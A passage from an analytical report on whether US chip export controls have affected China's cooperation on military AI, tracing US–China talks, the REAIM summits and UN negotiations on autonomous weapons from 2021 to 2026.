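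Some evidence suggests that fear of losing a race discourages restraint. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how American officials and companies cite competition with China to argue against regulating AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Abiri argues that such thinking also reduces international coordination to toothless declarations. But the belief that the United States is racing China also helped motivate the chip controls, so the controls and the reluctance to accept limits could share a cause without one producing the other.

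### Counting scarce chips

Any agreement to cap computing power would require a way to count chips. Export controls might help by keeping chips scarce and limiting the number of suppliers inspectors would have to watch.

The history of inspections suggests that counting is only part of the problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that it exposes the state to attack. Iraq obstructed weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had banned weapons to hide. Limits on large warships worked better between the world wars because spies could check them without inspections.

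Export controls give China a new reason to keep inspectors out, since anyone who counted its chips might learn which companies had evaded the controls. Washington could then punish those companies and close the supply route. Large AI data centers are hard to hide, but the controls also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are harder to trace. A growing domestic chip industry would add more factories to inspect.

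The civilian value of chips also makes them difficult to cap. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states may want to limit military competition without giving up useful civilian technology. A count of chips shows how much a country could compute, but not what it is computing, so a cap low enough to restrict military AI might also restrict much civilian computing.

Information could even do harm without a cap. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with maximum enmity face a 50% risk of disaster when neither knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. The risk rises to 67% when each knows both teams' capabilities, if capability varies over the same range as safety. A team in the model takes the greatest risks when it knows that its rival is close behind.

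### Keeping the subjects apart

Governments may also negotiate about military AI without much regard to chips. Hostile states have an interest in avoiding accidental war, and they can exchange warnings without trusting each other. Tension can also give them more to discuss. The national security website War on the Rocks published an analysis of past agreements, which found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

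Domestic politics may affect cooperation more than trade policy does. In a book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible. A new American president might therefore start talks that a predecessor could not, even if the chip controls stayed the same.

### What to look for in the record

These explanations lead to different expectations about when China would cooperate, how its officials would explain their decisions, and what they would ask for.

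| Explanation | Timing | Stated reasons | Demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls signal hostility | Cooperation falls after major controls and recovers slowly | Containment and bad faith | Broad assurances and better treatment |
| China links the issues | Talks stop after new controls and resume after concessions | The controls themselves | Specific licenses or removals from the Entity List |
| China fears fixed inferiority | China refuses caps but still accepts talks | Unequal rules and a right to develop | Access to technology or larger cuts by the leader |
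| Both sides race | Both avoid limits as competition grows | The need to keep up | Freedom to build |
| The weaker side wants restraint | Interest in caps grows as China falls behind | Accidents and the cost of an arms race | Binding limits on the United States |
| Washington trades the controls | Easing and agreement come together | Mutual concessions | Chips in exchange for limits |
| Scarcity makes counting easier | Proposals for inspections appear while chips are scarce | Practical verification | Chip registers and inspections |
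| Governments separate the issues | Talks do not follow changes in the controls | Reasons specific to military AI | Nothing about chips |
| The two states' aims conflict | Refusals begin before October 2022 and continue if controls ease | Objections to the US-led order | Changes that go well beyond chip policy |

Periods when Washington eased the controls are especially useful for testing these predictions. If Beijing had withheld talks as a bargaining tactic, it should have resumed them soon after getting what it asked for, whereas a few new licenses would not have restored its trust if the controls had destroyed it.

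Specific demands are better evidence of whether the controls reduce China's willingness to cooperate than complaints are. If Chinese officials promise to resume talks in return for a particular export license, Washington can test the promise by granting the license.

Opposing effects could also cancel out. In the bargaining example, controls that cut the weaker state's trust from 60% to about 43% would leave the net benefit of a deal unchanged at 3. A researcher would see steady cooperation and might conclude that the controls had no effect, even though they had made the weaker state both more suspicious and more in need of a deal.

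## What happened to US–China talks on military AI as the controls tightened?

The United States and China reached their first agreements on AI while Washington was tightening its chip controls. In November 2023, a month after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced stricter chip thresholds, the two presidents agreed to hold AI talks. Chinese officials objected to the controls, and Americans who attended the 2024 talks in Geneva recall that these objections displaced much of the discussion of safety. In November 2026, four days after BIS announced its rule on rented chips, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an agreement on human involvement in military decisions. The agreements demanded little of either government, and neither government can check whether the other is keeping them.

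| Date | Step | Nearest major change in US chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| November 15, 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks | Stricter thresholds, 29 days earlier |
| May 14, 2024 | AI talks in Geneva | The same thresholds, seven months earlier |
| November 16, 2024 | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons use | Memory and toolmaker controls, 16 days later |
| May 13–15, 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to start a government AI dialogue | Easier licensing for the H200, four months earlier |
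| September 25, 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Remote-access rule, 52 days later |
| November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss humans in military decisions | Remote-access rule, three days earlier |

Three of these steps came during the annual meetings of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose hosts set the dates long in advance. BIS also announced its main rules of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026 between October and December. The short gaps are therefore partly coincidental.

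### How AI got onto the agenda

The Biden administration pushed for AI talks, but Beijing was slow to agree. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials first gave the idea a "cold shoulder". They felt that competition over AI was intensifying, and they were unhappy with the export controls. They later decided that the world expected leadership from the two strongest AI powers and that they had little to lose by talking.

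This is the clearest first-hand evidence that the controls made Beijing less willing to talk. But Beijing's reluctance faded even though Washington had not eased the controls. Xi Jinping agreed to the talks when he met Joe Biden in Woodside, California, two days before the stricter thresholds took effect.

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on the same staff, describes Beijing's attitude differently. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China had long sought such a dialogue because it hoped to gain access to American technology. Both men could be right if Beijing resisted talks confined to safety but welcomed talks in which it could bring up chips.

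### Geneva, May 2024

The two delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America, chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reproduces the Foreign Ministry's list of participants. The list includes China's science and industry ministries and the US Commerce Department, which writes the export rules. It names no defense ministry on either side, so the delegates were poorly placed to negotiate about weapons.

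The two governments published separate summaries the next day. Beijing protested American "restrictions and pressure" in AI, while Washington said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of the technology (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Beijing's complaint may have covered more than chips. In August 2023, Biden had ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, and shortly before the Geneva talks, Reuters reported that his administration was planning restrictions on the most advanced AI models.

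Four people who attended the talks told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, whereas the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. McGuire also remembers Chinese diplomats complaining about chips.

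In all of these accounts, the chip dispute took up time the Americans had wanted to spend on safety, but the accounts may understate what else happened. China sent officials from its technology ministries as well as diplomats, and its Foreign Ministry reported that both sides had explained how they viewed and managed AI risks. The participants who have spoken publicly are American, and McGuire favors tighter controls. The *Los Angeles Times* describes a US delegation with high hopes, but American officials had told reporters before the meeting that they expected no concrete agreements.

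Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to limit any capability as "a trap". He was describing a general suspicion of American limits, although critics of the controls could cite his remark. If he is right, Beijing would have distrusted US proposals on military AI even with free access to chips, though the controls may have deepened that distrust. Sullivan also believed that Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi accepted the need for some cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans.

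### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022, the United States committed to keeping humans in control of its nuclear weapons. On May 2, 2024, State Department official Paul Dean urged China and Russia to make the same commitment, according to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024). *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published by Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) a week after the Geneva talks, suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for future talks.

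In Lima on November 16, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the *Los Angeles Times* describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Either country could still let AI analyze radar warnings and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final choice. McGuire calls the statement sensible but doubts that it can serve as a model for harder agreements. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both governments would willingly give up advantages from AI.

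BIS released its controls on high-bandwidth memory 16 days after the Lima meeting. China retaliated the next day by banning exports of gallium and several other materials to the United States, but it did not renounce the statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Nobody can say whether the new controls made Beijing less willing to take a further step, because Donald Trump took office seven weeks later and his administration had little interest in AI talks.

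### The quiet of 2025

The planned second round of talks never reached the agenda after Trump's inauguration, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). RSIS had warned in 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested". Gewirtz recalls Vice President JD Vance and other officials mocking the idea of AI safety. Both men served Biden and might be inclined to fault his successor, but Trump's public hostility to AI regulation supports their account.

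Washington's easing of export controls in 2025 is not a good test of whether Beijing was withholding AI talks to win concessions, because Washington was not interested in talks. It promised in July to license Nvidia's H20 chip again and suspended an expansion of the Entity List in November, but talks would not have taken place even if Beijing had been willing.

Unofficial contacts seem to have continued through the gap. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the technology policy scholar R. David Edelman draws on seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, which suggests his first meetings were around 2019, well before the first chip rule.

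### Beijing, May 2026

Washington's attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model highly capable of finding and exploiting software weaknesses. American officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, and on May 19 China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI.

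It is unclear which government first asked for talks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told ChinaTalk before the summit that he thought the United States was pushing the subject. But Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* cites a source briefed on China's outreach who said Beijing had proposed a formal dialogue led by Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister. If the source is right, Beijing sought talks while most of the chip controls were still in force.

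Accounts also differ on whether the leaders discussed chips. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting", according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026). Fudan University quotes him as saying that the controls were "not a major topic". On his way home, Trump first told reporters that the issue had not come up, then said that it had.

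Around the time of the summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. Together, those 750,000 chips would have about 85% of the computing performance of all the AI chips Huawei was expected to produce in 2026. But Beijing had not approved the imports, so the licenses seem unlikely to have been a reward for agreeing to talks.

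Trivium China concludes that easing chip controls was no longer a top priority for Beijing, because they push Chinese companies to use domestic chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also says that China had become less anxious for relief. On this view, the faster growth of China's chip industry may have removed an obstacle to talks, since Beijing has less reason to hold them up over chips it does not plan to buy.

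Other evidence suggests the grievance remains. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) listed looser controls among Xi's main requests in September. Fudan University calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. Beijing could, without contradiction, refuse the H200 and still object to controls on chipmaking tools, or to Washington's claim to decide what Chinese companies may buy.

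### September 2026: a dialogue run by economic officials

Bessent and Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the meeting as economic and trade consultations and mentions AI in one sentence at the end. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had held one in Geneva two years earlier.

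Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced that the two countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence" and would hold the next exchange by November. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, confirmed this in nearly the same words but used the term "AI" rather than "Super Intelligence". Both governments also said they had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

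The Chinese ministry added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This could be more useful in a military accident than the AI channel, because it would connect the people who control the weapons. But it does not mention AI, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that China's one-page statement gave few details.

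Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, doubts that the incident channel is significant and suggests it may only mean that Bessent and He will answer each other's calls in a crisis. Prescott also cites a *WIRED* report that Trump had not approved a more formal version and that China was noncommittal. The Chinese ministry's written agreement to establish a channel is a firmer commitment than that report suggests, but neither government explained in its announcement how the channel would work.

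Bessent and He, the economic officials handling the AI talks, also negotiate over tariffs, so they can easily trade concessions on one subject for concessions on the other. But neither commands armed forces, and a treasury secretary is unlikely to know why a drone has crossed a border.

In public, Trump was at least as reluctant as Beijing. On September 22 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Standing beside him at the White House that day, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

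### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods at their next meeting for testing advanced models and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later BIS announced its rule on rented chips. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

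Beijing did not retaliate by refusing to cooperate on AI, though it had an obvious opportunity to do so. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that competition over AI would not affect this agreement.

In the same interview, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human. These rules would differ greatly in a campaign as fast as the Maven-assisted strikes on Iran, which hit about one target every 86 seconds on the first day. The first would require a person to take part in the decision to strike each target, while under the last a president could approve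 the war and let AI choose every target after that.

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The only evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is therefore a statement by one American official, who listed it among the trip's main achievements. The agreement is good evidence that Beijing kept talking after a major new restriction, though it only weakly suggests that China accepted a new limit on its armed forces.

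### Taiwan, sanctions and distrust of arms control

Beijing has often cut military contacts with Washington for reasons unrelated to chips. In August 2022, two months before the first chip rule, it canceled several military dialogues after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In June 2023, China declined a meeting between Li Shangfu, its defense minister since March, and US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Chinese officials pointed to the sanctions Washington had imposed on Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. Beijing removed Li as defense minister that October.

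Austin met Li's successor, Dong Jun, on May 31, 2024, in the first meeting between the two countries' defense chiefs since November 2022. The 2022 meeting took place about six weeks after the first chip rule, so the break in meetings did not begin with that rule.

At nuclear talks on November 6, 2023, American officials proposed three measures to their Chinese counterparts: notices of missile launches, a crisis hotline, and steps to avoid incidents in space. Liang and Kuramitsu report that by the following May, Beijing had given no substantive answer and had declined a second meeting. On July 17, 2024, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China was holding off on further consultations because of US arms sales to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that the State Department had approved four arms packages since December, worth about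 $1 billion in total.

This episode shows that Beijing is willing to link arms control openly to another dispute. It has not publicly announced a suspension of AI talks over chip controls, though its delegates may have gone further in private. The Taiwan arms sales that Beijing officially cited may have been a convenient reason for a decision made on other grounds, since China had already declined the second meeting by mid-May, before the two largest weapons packages of 2024.

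One such reason is the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) long-standing distrust of arms control. McGuire reports that leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and say the Soviet Union weakened itself by making concessions. He adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, after which Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year. If this distrust explains Beijing's reluctance, lifting the chip controls would do little to overcome it.

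### Fear of advanced AI

Chinese interest in AI safety grew while Washington was tightening the controls. Sheehan found that the 2024 version of a Chinese AI safety framework had little on extreme risks, while the 2025 version had more on misuse and loss of human control. People involved in the process told him that the government had put these risks on its agenda but had not decided what it thought of them. Singer adds that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic cofounder found the results similar to his company's.

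Mythos then gave both governments a concrete danger to discuss. Sheehan had heard that some Chinese officials dismissed it as another cyber problem, while others seemed shaken. The talks resumed about a month after Mythos was released, but about ten months after Washington promised to resume licensing the H20. The timing therefore fits fear of advanced AI better than the easing of chip controls.

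The controls might have contributed indirectly to the talks by making China feel weaker. Bessent said in May that China was interested in discussing guardrails because of the American lead. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that leading laboratories complained of a shortage of computing power. But if China sought restraint because it was falling behind, it should want limits on American AI, and the Chinese summaries of Geneva and the September summit contain no request for them.

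The dialogue has also focused on dangers that the two governments share. In May, Bessent said its purpose was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. According to Fudan University, this moves the discussion away from military competition between the two countries. Fear of hackers can lead Beijing to join talks without making it more willing to restrict the PLA.

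### Comparing the explanations with the record

Beijing has still cooperated after new chip controls, contrary to the strongest version of the cooperation claim, that controls make it refuse to cooperate at all. In November 2023 it agreed to talks a month after new controls. It did not withdraw from the nuclear statement after the controls of December 2024, and in November 2026 it went ahead with a summit discussion of AI three days after BIS announced another restriction.

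There is better evidence for the weaker claim that the controls made the talks more difficult. Gewirtz remembers them as one reason for China's early reluctance, and participants' accounts suggest that the controls made the first official meeting, in Geneva, less productive. It is harder to say how much progress was lost, because the Americans expected no agreement in Geneva and the two presidents approved the nuclear statement within six months anyway.

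The controls could have kept both governments from proposing more ambitious agreements. Published accounts of the talks mention no offer to inspect military AI or limit its use in conventional weapons. The closest comparison is the American proposal for missile launch notices, which was modest but would have required China to share military information. Beijing did not respond to the proposal and later blamed Taiwan for the breakdown of the nuclear talks.

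## How have China and Russia acted in wider negotiations on military AI?

In arms control forums, China objected to technology restrictions before the October 2022 chip rule and has objected more sharply since. But it has seldom raised the subject in negotiations on military AI, and it is not known to have cited chips as the reason for refusing an agreement. China endorsed an international text on military AI four months after the chip rule, then declined to endorse the next two. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, it has favored a very narrow ban since 2018. Russia faces much broader chip controls than China, but it opposed binding rules both before and after they were imposed.

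Dozens of governments take part in these negotiations, and most can buy advanced chips freely. Unlike the talks between Washington and Beijing, the negotiations therefore allow a comparison between governments that face chip export controls and those that don't.

### China's complaints about technology barriers

In December 2021 China submitted its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to a UN conference on conventional weapons. The paper urges major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and to make sure that people can stop a weapon at any time. It also proposes a universal international regime for military AI. Its last paragraph, on trade, calls on governments to "remove man-made barriers in the field of science and technology" and to stop "overstretching the notion of national security".

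Later that month China won a UN General Assembly vote on a related resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), by 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions. "Peaceful uses" is a term from the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which recognize a right to exchange related technology for civilian purposes. In the resolution, the Assembly expresses concern about "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" and asks the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The resolution does not mention chips or AI, but it put export controls on the agenda of the Assembly's disarmament committee.

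China was more specific in its own submission of April 2022, *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022). It named semiconductors and AI among the fields in which "certain countries" were blocking technology transfers. It also accused those countries of trying to create a new COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc.

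All of this came before the October 2022 rule, so that rule did not create the grievance, though earlier measures, such as those against Huawei, may have.

Chinese officials used harsher language after October 2022. China's ambassador, Zhang (2023), told a Security Council briefing on AI that "a certain developed country" was seeking technological hegemony and putting up barriers to hold others back. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for AI in general. In the text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes "creating barriers and disrupting the global AI supply chain". The Diplomat (2023) read this as implicit criticism of US export controls. Xi made the announcement one day after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its chip thresholds, but his officials must have written most of the text earlier. Four weeks later,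 he and Joe Biden agreed to hold talks on AI.

The General Assembly adopted a third version of the "peaceful uses" resolution on December 2, 2024, the same day BIS released its controls on high-bandwidth memory. SIPRI (2024), a peace research institute in Stockholm, compared the three versions. The latest describes restrictions as "increasing" and says they include coercive measures that violate international law. China also dropped the earlier resolutions' demand that the groups of countries that coordinate export controls be open to every state. The 2024 text asks only that these groups be transparent and inclusive.

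Support for the resolutions grew from 78 votes in 2021 to 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024. According to SIPRI, many governments see them as an attempt to discredit American controls on chips and other technology. But SIPRI also thinks China has drawn on wider grievances among developing countries, including over Western sanctions.

Despite those grievances about export controls, at least one of China's supporters has sought limits on military AI. Brazil abstained on the resolution in 2022 and voted for it in 2024. In 2026 it was one of seven countries that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons.

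China has complained less about technology restrictions in its own recent papers on military AI. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs submitted to the UN in April, repeats most of the themes of the 2021 paper. But it drops the demand to remove barriers and asks only that efforts to reduce risk not hinder "innovation and peaceful uses of technologies". China's *Working paper* (2025) for a November meeting on conventional weapons supports further talks on autonomous weapons and does not mention technology restrictions. A white paper from the same month, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), covers security in emerging fields in one chapter and peaceful uses of technology in another.

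Beijing seems to raise its complaint about the chip controls mainly in debates about trade and AI in general. If it were making its agreement to rules on military AI conditional on access to chips, it would probably have pressed that demand harder in these papers as the controls tightened. The dispute has not ended practical cooperation, even on export controls. SIPRI found that China still took part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, and saw few if any signs that the resolutions had harmed the group's work.

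### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where governments discuss principles for using AI in armed forces. Each summit has produced a text that governments can endorse without any legal obligation. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives the record of the two largest AI powers:

| Summit | Text | Countries endorsing | China | United States |
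|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by mid-2026 | No | No |

The last figure comes from the list of endorsers in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that China stayed out in both 2023 and 2024, but it treats the two earlier texts as one, while RSIS distinguishes between them.

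China's endorsement in 2023 is some evidence against the claim that chip controls make it refuse to cooperate. The October 2022 rule had been in force for four months, and Dutch and Japanese controls were on the way. China could have snubbed the Dutch hosts with almost no consequences.

China's refusal in 2024 fits the claim better. By then the Dutch and Japanese controls had taken effect and BIS had tightened its thresholds. Days before the Seoul summit, the Netherlands, which co-hosted it, had extended its licensing to two more ASML machines. But the text had also changed, and the Seoul document called for human control and involvement in both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the steps that inform it. Two months later, Xi and Biden affirmed human control only over the decision, so Beijing may have objected to the broader wording. That cannot be the whole explanation, because China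 also declined the 2026 text, which left out nuclear weapons.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarizes the Chinese government's account of the 2026 summit. Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official who led the Chinese delegation, said that countries should abandon their "obsession with absolute military advantage", keep weapons under human control and support the UN's role. The account contains no reason for declining the declaration and no reference to chips.

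Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, did offer reasons. He wrote that phrases such as "responsible use" were vague, that the framework could entrench Western technological dominance, and that China needed freedom to develop military AI while it was catching up. *Beijing Daily* is the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, so officials probably did not object to the article, but Jin was not speaking for the government.

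The worry about Western dominance is a form of the fear of permanent inferiority, and chip controls could strengthen that fear. Jin's argument about freedom to develop weapons would apply even if China could buy every chip it wanted.

China's preference for the UN is another possible reason, although China endorsed the 2023 text, which also came from outside the UN. RSIS doubts that competition between the two forums explains the falling support for REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI.

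The United States also refused the 2026 text, although nobody restricts its supply of chips. Several people at the summit told Waldersee that tensions between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will not follow them. This problem would exist even without export controls.

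The 2026 text was also more specific than its predecessors, with 20 principles that included clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight where security permits. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed on the day. India and Brazil are among the countries missing from the later list of signatories, and neither faces export controls comparable to those on China.

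The United States also declined the document, so export controls are not needed to explain China's refusal. The two governments may have had different reasons, however, so the American refusal does not show whether China would have signed if it had access to chips. The controls are also not needed to explain the votes on a 2025 General Assembly resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, which suggests that countries protect their most important weapons from outside rules whether or not they face export controls.

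The timing in 2026 offers a weak test of whether easing the controls helps. China declined to endorse the text three weeks after BIS opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200. If Beijing had been withholding its endorsement to get better chips, this would have been a natural time to give it. However, Beijing did not want its companies to buy the H200, so it may not have seen the new policy as a concession.

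The REAIM summits may become less important. UNIDIR (2026), the UN disarmament institute, described them as being at "an inflection point" while UN work on military AI grows, and RSIS reported in February that no fourth summit had been arranged.

### The American declaration

At the Hague summit in February 2023, the United States also launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that join promise to test their military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The promises are not legally binding. More than 50 countries had joined by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

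China probably stayed out of the declaration mainly because of its sponsor. American officials had written it and American diplomats were recruiting supporters, whereas China had called for rules that all countries would make together. In the same week, China endorsed the Call to Action, whose host was a smaller country. The declaration's content is a less likely reason, since China's own 2021 paper had asked countries to train operators, follow the law of war and make sure that people could suspend a weapon at any time.

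Chip controls may have made the American declaration even less attractive to Beijing. But general rivalry is enough to explain why China would not endorse rules that Washington had written. The declaration also appeared after the October 2022 rule, so there is no Chinese response from before the rule to compare with this one.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The UN talks on autonomous weapons provide a longer record. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2014, its members have discussed weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 countries can block an agreement.

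China has said throughout that it supports a ban, but it defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In a working paper of July 2022, China (2022) proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have all of these characteristics:

- They carry enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
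- They kill regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

Suppose a drone searches an area for tanks and attacks any it recognizes, without an operator's approval. It lacks the third characteristic if someone can recall it, the fourth if it does not attack civilian cars, and the fifth if its software does not change during the flight. The ban would not clearly cover this drone, although it is the kind of weapon that most worries supporters of a treaty.

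The paper's other category is "acceptable" weapons, which always remain under human control, can be suspended at any time and comply with the law of war. Each country would decide how to regulate them. Many weapons would fit neither category. For example, a drone that spares civilians but cannot be recalled is not always under human control, but it also lacks at least one of the five characteristics that define the first category. China invited more work on how to measure autonomy and learning but did not explain how to treat such weapons.

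China's armed forces would give up very little under this proposal, because a weapon that kills without regard to its target would already violate the law of war, and commanders have little use for one they cannot stop. China came closest to addressing export controls in the paper when it warned that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defenses and "even their rights to use relevant technologies peacefully".

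China had listed the same five characteristics in a paper to the UN expert group in 2018. Its reluctance to accept a broad ban therefore predates both the main measures against Huawei and, by more than four years, the October 2022 rule. China did not withdraw its support for a narrow ban after the rule. In October 2024 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the convention "the most appropriate forum" for the issue and described negotiation as necessary. The expert group, which includes China, Russia and the United States, adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to the United Nations (2026).

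The convention's members then met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a set of rules. About 100 countries wanted those rules to be legally binding, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

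Early on November 21, the members agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some governments had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to the conference president, Julien Thöni. The decision does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes campaigners who called the decision a two-year delay and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called it a "significant achievement".

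Thöni said the work should establish which weapons the law of war already forbids and which ones countries can regulate. China similarly divides weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, but many governments would class far more weapons as unacceptable, so the hardest bargaining over China's definition is still to come.

The BIS rule on rented chips took effect on November 19, in the middle of the conference. Two days later, China could have blocked the decision alone but let it pass. This is better evidence of how China responded to the controls than a speech or an abstention, because the consensus rule gave Beijing a simple way to retaliate. Still, China gave up little by accepting two more years of talks in a forum it likes, where it can block any final text.

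### Russia before and after February 2022

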